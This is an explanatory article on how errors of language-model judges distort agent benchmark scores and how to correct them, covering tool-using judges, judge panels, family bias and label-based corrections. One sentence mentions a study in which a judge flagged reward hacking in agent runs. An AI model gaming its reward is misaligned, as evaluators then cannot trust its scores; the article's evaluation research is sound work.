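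Scale's own graders could give high scores to incorrect work. Coding models wrote 603 grading programs, and every one gave full marks to its reference answer. Shi and colleagues then changed the most important number in the deliverables for 38 tasks, and 25 of the 38 programs still gave full marks. The other 13 detected the wrong number, but it was one item in a weighted average, so the score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%. Testing a grader on a correct answer can reveal false fails, but finding false passes requires testing it on work with a known fault. The article recommends doing this for every new grader and failing the whole deliverable when a key figure is wrong.

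Scale now has professionals write a rubric, turns the items that can be checked exactly into programs, and leaves the rest to a judge. The programs also passed 99.5% of the items that the judge had passed. This figure leaves out the items that the judge failed, so it can't show whether the programs pass work that they should fail.

### Better evidence and instructions for the judge

Some errors arise because the judge never receives the evidence. When Shi and colleagues gave a judge a perfect reference answer to a financial memo task, the answer scored 0.5. The software that prepared the file had extracted the text and tables but dropped the charts. Adding a model that could read the charts raised the score to 0.98. The change also exposed a real fault in another model's memo, where a bar showed a gain instead of a loss.

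An agentic judge can look for missing evidence itself. *AJ-Bench* tests this by running the same judge model with and without tools on 516 attempts at 155 tasks. It reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (1 − m), which the table gives as a percentage.

| Work judged | GPT-5-mini, no tools | GPT-5-mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web searches | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
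| Deep web searches | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| File systems | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Slides | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Text documents | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Both judges improved with tools on every kind of work, most on slides and least on databases. F1 does not give f and m separately, but it limits their possible values. If half of the slide attempts succeeded, an F1 of 45.1 means that GPT-5-mini without tools wrongly failed at least 42% of the successful ones, whatever its f was. With tools, its m was at most 38%. Tools must therefore have reduced false fails on slides, but f could have risen or fallen.

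Tools do not make up for every weakness in the model. GPT-5-mini with tools scored lower (72.4) than Gemini 3 Pro without them (75.1). More reasoning did not always help either. GPT-5-mini with tools scored 76.0 at medium effort and 73.8 at high effort. The results for broad web searches need extra caution because their reference labels came from a vote among six language models.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, compared five ways of prompting a judge on four sets of expert-graded work. One set consists of logs from agents that tried to order DNA through a supplier's software interface. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a single prompt containing the whole rubric gave an average error of 3.8% of the scale. The error was 8.6% when the judge graded each rubric item in a separate call, 13.3% with a rubric rewritten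 by a model, and 18.8% with automatic prompt optimisation.

The report's main result is that the single prompt reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. However, the baseline judges also used a single rubric prompt and ran on weaker models, so the reduction mainly reflects the change of model. Comparing prompts on the same model gives better evidence for using a simple prompt, although all the models are now old.

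In October 2026, Google suggested having separate evaluators each score one criterion, so that polished writing does not raise the marks for accuracy, as Lagonsin reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026). Sunkavalli's essay study supports this as a way to reduce the halo effect, but that does not guarantee a lower total error. RAND's results suggest that whether separate scoring reduces error depends on the judge. On biology answers with up to 22 items to check, separate calls cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%, while GPT-4.1's error rose from 12.0% to 14.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Anyone using a model as a judge can test separate and combined scoring on the same labelled sample, and Dev and colleagues advise checking any automatic grader against experts in the field before relying on it.

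### A judge from an uninvolved family

Using a judge whose developer has no agent in the comparison removes family preference, but it does not correct other judge errors. In an earlier example, a judge that favoured the agent from its own family scored two agents at 0.39 and 0.32, although both had a true success rate of 0.30. An outside judge with f = 0.30 and m = 0.05 for both agents would score each at 0.495. This removes the false lead, but both scores are further from the true rate.

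There is little direct evidence that using an outside judge, from a family not being tested, reduces family bias. Prasad and colleagues used GLM-5.2 as an outside judge of reward hacking, and it flagged about as many runs as GPT-5.4 did, but similar totals do not show that it treated the families more equally. An outside judge may also have been trained on text written by one of the tested models, which would reintroduce a preference. If a benchmark covers all the leading developers, the only outside judges available may be much weaker models.

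Some evaluators might instead keep several judges and exclude each one from grading its own family, but this can create a new bias. Suppose Claude, GPT and Gemini judges favour no family but differ in severity, and give equally good work 80, 72 and 70 points respectively. If each agent receives the average from the two judges outside its family, Claude agents get 71, GPT agents 75 and Gemini agents 76. Claude agents score lowest because they are the only ones the most lenient judge never grades. The evaluator would have to adjust for each judge's severity before averaging.

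### Judge panels and correlated errors

A panel helps when its members make different mistakes. If three judges each have a false pass rate of f and err independently, a majority wrongly passes a failed attempt with probability

3f²(1 − f) + f³

The table applies this to judges with f = 0.30 and m = 0.05, and adds a stricter rule that all three must pass the attempt. In the rows with correlated errors, the three judges share a single verdict half the time and err independently the other half, so any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

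| Rule | f | m |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| Majority, independent errors | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| Majority, correlated errors | 25.8% | 2.9% |
| All must pass, independent errors | 2.7% | 14.3% |
| All must pass, correlated errors | 16.4% | 9.6% |

Correlated errors halve the benefit of the majority vote. They do more harm to the stricter rule, making its false pass rate six times as high. A majority vote also increases error when most judges are wrong. The average judge in *Beyond Consensus* accepted about 75% of invalid programming feedback, and a majority vote of three such judges would accept 84% if their errors were independent.

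Averaging scores has a similar limit. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of r, a panel of k judges reduces random error as much as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges would. At r = 0.5, three judges count as 1.5 and nine count as 1.8, and no number of judges counts as more than 2.

Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. A panel is weaker when its judges are wrong on the same attempts, but accurate judges also agree with each other, so an evaluator needs some reference labels to tell shared errors from shared accuracy.

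*Judging judges*, the software company DataRobot's account of its own tests, reports that majority votes by panels of three or five large open-weight models were no more accurate than a single judge or one picked at random. All three methods agreed with human labels about 96% of the time. If the single judges had erred independently on 4% of cases, a vote of three would have agreed about 99.5% of the time. The models probably shared most of their errors, or the human labels were wrong in some of the cases counted as errors.

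A panel of judges reduces family preference but doesn't remove it. If one of three judges adds 0.75 points to the scores of agents from its own family, their average scores rise by 0.25. These bonuses cancel out in the ranking if every tested family has a judge on the panel and all the judges favour their own family equally. However, an agent whose developer has no judge on the panel gets no bonus. One judge can also still decide borderline cases, as with TraceDance's three-judge panel.

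### Correcting a score with human labels

If people have labelled a sample of attempts, the evaluator can estimate f and m and undo their effect. The pass-rate formula can be written as q = f + p(1 − m − f). Solving it for the true success rate gives

p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)

For the lenient judge with f = 0.30 and m = 0.05, a measured pass rate of 0.495 gives a corrected pass rate of p = 0.195/0.65 = 0.30. The correction removes the average distortion, including the general leniency that would remain with a panel or an outside judge, but it does not identify which individual verdicts were wrong.

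The price is a wider margin of error. Dividing by 0.65 multiplies the sampling error of q by 1/0.65, or about 1.5. With 500 judged attempts, the standard error of q is 2.2 percentage points, and it becomes 3.4 after the correction. That still treats f and m as known exactly. When they come from a separate labelled sample, their uncertainty adds to the total:

variance of p ≈ [var(q) + (1 − p)² var(f) + p² var(m)] / (1 − m − f)²

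If the labelled sample has 200 attempts, 60 successful and 140 failed, the standard error of the corrected score is 5.6 points and the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 41%. The uncertainty in f contributes more than the other two terms together, because most attempts fail and f applies to the failures.

More judge verdicts would not help much, because the standard error would still be 4.4 points with an unlimited number of them. If the 200 labelled attempts are a random sample of this agent's work, the evaluator could ignore the judge and report the 30% that people passed, with a standard error of only 3.2 points. The simple correction is therefore most useful when the labels come from other attempts on which the judge has the same error rates. When the labels come from the same agent's attempts, a method that combines the human verdicts with the judge's is better.

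The formula can also give impossible or unstable results. If the judge passes 28% of attempts and the estimate of f is 30%, the corrected success rate is below zero. If m + f is close to 1, the divisor is close to zero, and small errors in q produce large changes in p. The labelled attempts must also be typical. If people label only the attempts on which two judges disagree, the evaluator will measure the judge on hard cases and overestimate its error rates.

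Because people disagree, it matters how many of them label each attempt. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations based on ratings of toxic comments and chatbot safety. The usual three to five raters per item were often too few, and capturing the full range of opinion took more than ten. But when the goal was to match the majority verdict, as it usually is for pass-or-fail labels, a fixed budget was better spent on many items with a few raters each.

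### Why each family needs its own error rates

Applying the same correction to all agents does not remove family preference. In the earlier example, a biased judge scored two equally good agents at 0.39 and 0.32. If the evaluator pools equal numbers of labelled attempts from each agent, the estimate of f is 0.10, halfway between the agents' true values of 0.15 and 0.05.

| | Related agent | Unrelated agent | False lead |
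|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 0.39 | 0.32 | 7.0 points |
| Corrected with pooled f = 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 8.2 points |
| Corrected with separate f | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The pooled correction brings the average of the two scores to the right value but makes the false lead larger. It subtracts the same amount from both scores, which leaves the gap between them unchanged, and then divides by 0.85, which widens the gap. Only correcting each score with its own error rates removes the false lead.

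Estimating a separate error rate for each family requires many labels. To estimate the difference between f = 0.05 and f = 0.08 with a 95% margin of error of three percentage points, an evaluator needs about 520 labelled failures from each family. Differences of that size can matter at the top of a close ranking. A family may also be too broad a group, because two agents built on related models can fail in different ways. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) argue in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that the evaluator has to estimate the judge's bias anew for every model.

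Dorner and colleagues show that even a judge that agrees with human labels 95% of the time can put an agent's score 5 points too high or too low. If it scores one agent 5 points too high and another 5 points too low, the gap between them is wrong by 10 points.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues also study how much a judge can add to a random sample of human labels on the same model's work. A standard method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's pass rate on a large set of attempts and subtracts the difference between the judge's and the humans' pass rates on the labelled attempts. For the lenient judge, the corrected pass rate is 0.495 − 0.195 = 0.30. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts correlate weakly with the human ones.

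Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can beat this refined version when verdicts are yes or no. The judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. This limit holds even if judge verdicts are free and unlimited. In the notation used here,

r² = p(1 − p)(1 − m − f)² / (q(1 − q))

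The paper's main theorem applies when the judge's rate of agreement with the labels is at least 50% and no higher than the graded model's true success rate. In that case r² cannot exceed 0.5, so using the judge can at most halve the number of human labels a study needs, for example from 200 to 100.

If an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts, a judge that agrees with the labels 90% of the time makes 10 errors, as many as there are real failures. Its verdicts are therefore a poor guide to how many attempts failed.

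The condition excludes many agentic benchmarks. If an agent succeeds on 30% of attempts, no judge can have an agreement that is both above 50% and below 30%. The general limit still applies, and it varies widely:

| True success rate | m | f | Agreement | Does the theorem apply? | Labels worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 90% | yes | 1.6 times as many |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 95% | no | 2.5 times as many |
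| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 95% | no | 4.6 times as many |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 77.5% | no | 1.6 times as many |

A good judge can therefore reduce the number of labels needed on a hard benchmark by well over half, provided that checking the work is much easier than doing it. The lenient judge in the last row saves few labels, even though the theorem does not cover it. With 200 labels, it could at best lower the standard error from 3.2 points to 2.6.

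In tests on exam questions and chat answers, the limit stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem does not depend on model generation. It assumes that people label a random sample and that the method is unbiased, and a method that accepts a little bias can sometimes do better.

### Error rates known only within limits

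An evaluator who has few labels but knows the judge's error rates approximately can use the correction formula to estimate a range for the true pass rate. For example, if f is between 0.20 and 0.35 and m is between 0.02 and 0.08, a measured pass rate of 0.495 means the true rate is between 0.23 and 0.41.

Shen and colleagues use such limits to get a single estimate, with a method called constrained maximum likelihood. Each labelled attempt falls into one of four groups, according to whether it succeeded and whether the judge passed it. Each unlabelled attempt falls into one of two groups, passed or failed by the judge. The method finds the values of p, m and f that make all six counts most probable, while keeping m and f within the limits. Without limits, a small labelled sample can push the estimates to implausible values.

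In their tests, the limits on f are calculated from the labelled sample and have a 75% probability of containing its true value. The range narrows as labels are added. If the judge passed 6 of 20 labelled failures, f would have to lie between about 0.21 and 0.43, and if it passed 42 of 140, between about 0.26 and 0.35.

The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all attempts alike, which is the same effect as adding roughly 10% more labels. A version that groups attempts by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates for each group lowered the mean squared error by up to 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

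Limits that exclude the true rates cause a bias that more data will not remove. On hard benchmarks, where most attempts fail, a wrong limit on f does the most harm. The tests covered toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, so the size of the gain on agents' work is unknown. An evaluator who borrows one set of limits for every agent would also bring back the problem with pooled error rates.

### What a benchmark report should disclose

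To compare two benchmark scores, a reader first needs to know that the same judge produced them. The exact model version matters, as Sunkavalli found with older and newer essay judges. So do the full prompt, the rubric, the rule that turns verdicts into a score, and the information and tools available to the judge.

The report should also show how much the verdicts vary when the judge and its input stay the same. Google's guidance, as Lagonsin describes it, starts with repeated runs. Shi and colleagues show the need for them with a judge that scored three identical copies of one output 0, 0.125 and 0.175.

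Google's second recommendation is to compare the judge with experts using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa. But a single kappa can hide a difference between families. Counts for each family are more useful, as in this hypothetical example:

| Agents | Labelled failures | Wrongly passed | Labelled successes | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own family | 140 | 21 | 60 | 3 |
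| Other family | 140 | 7 | 60 | 3 |

A reader can calculate from these counts that f is 15% for models from the judge's family and 5% for the others, while m is 5% for both. The 10-point difference in f has a 95% interval of about 3 to 17 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The reader can then correct each family's score separately, which would be impossible if only the overall agreement of 91.5% were published.

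A second judge from another developer should rescore the same attempts, or a random sample from every agent if the full set costs too much. Google also recommends using at least two different models, and suggests that their agreement can reveal declining quality without immediate human review. This check misses errors that both models make. The report should give both judges' scores for each agent, because an average would hide any change in the ranking between judges. If the order of two agents depends on the judge, the evaluator has reason to collect more human labels for those two before naming a winner.
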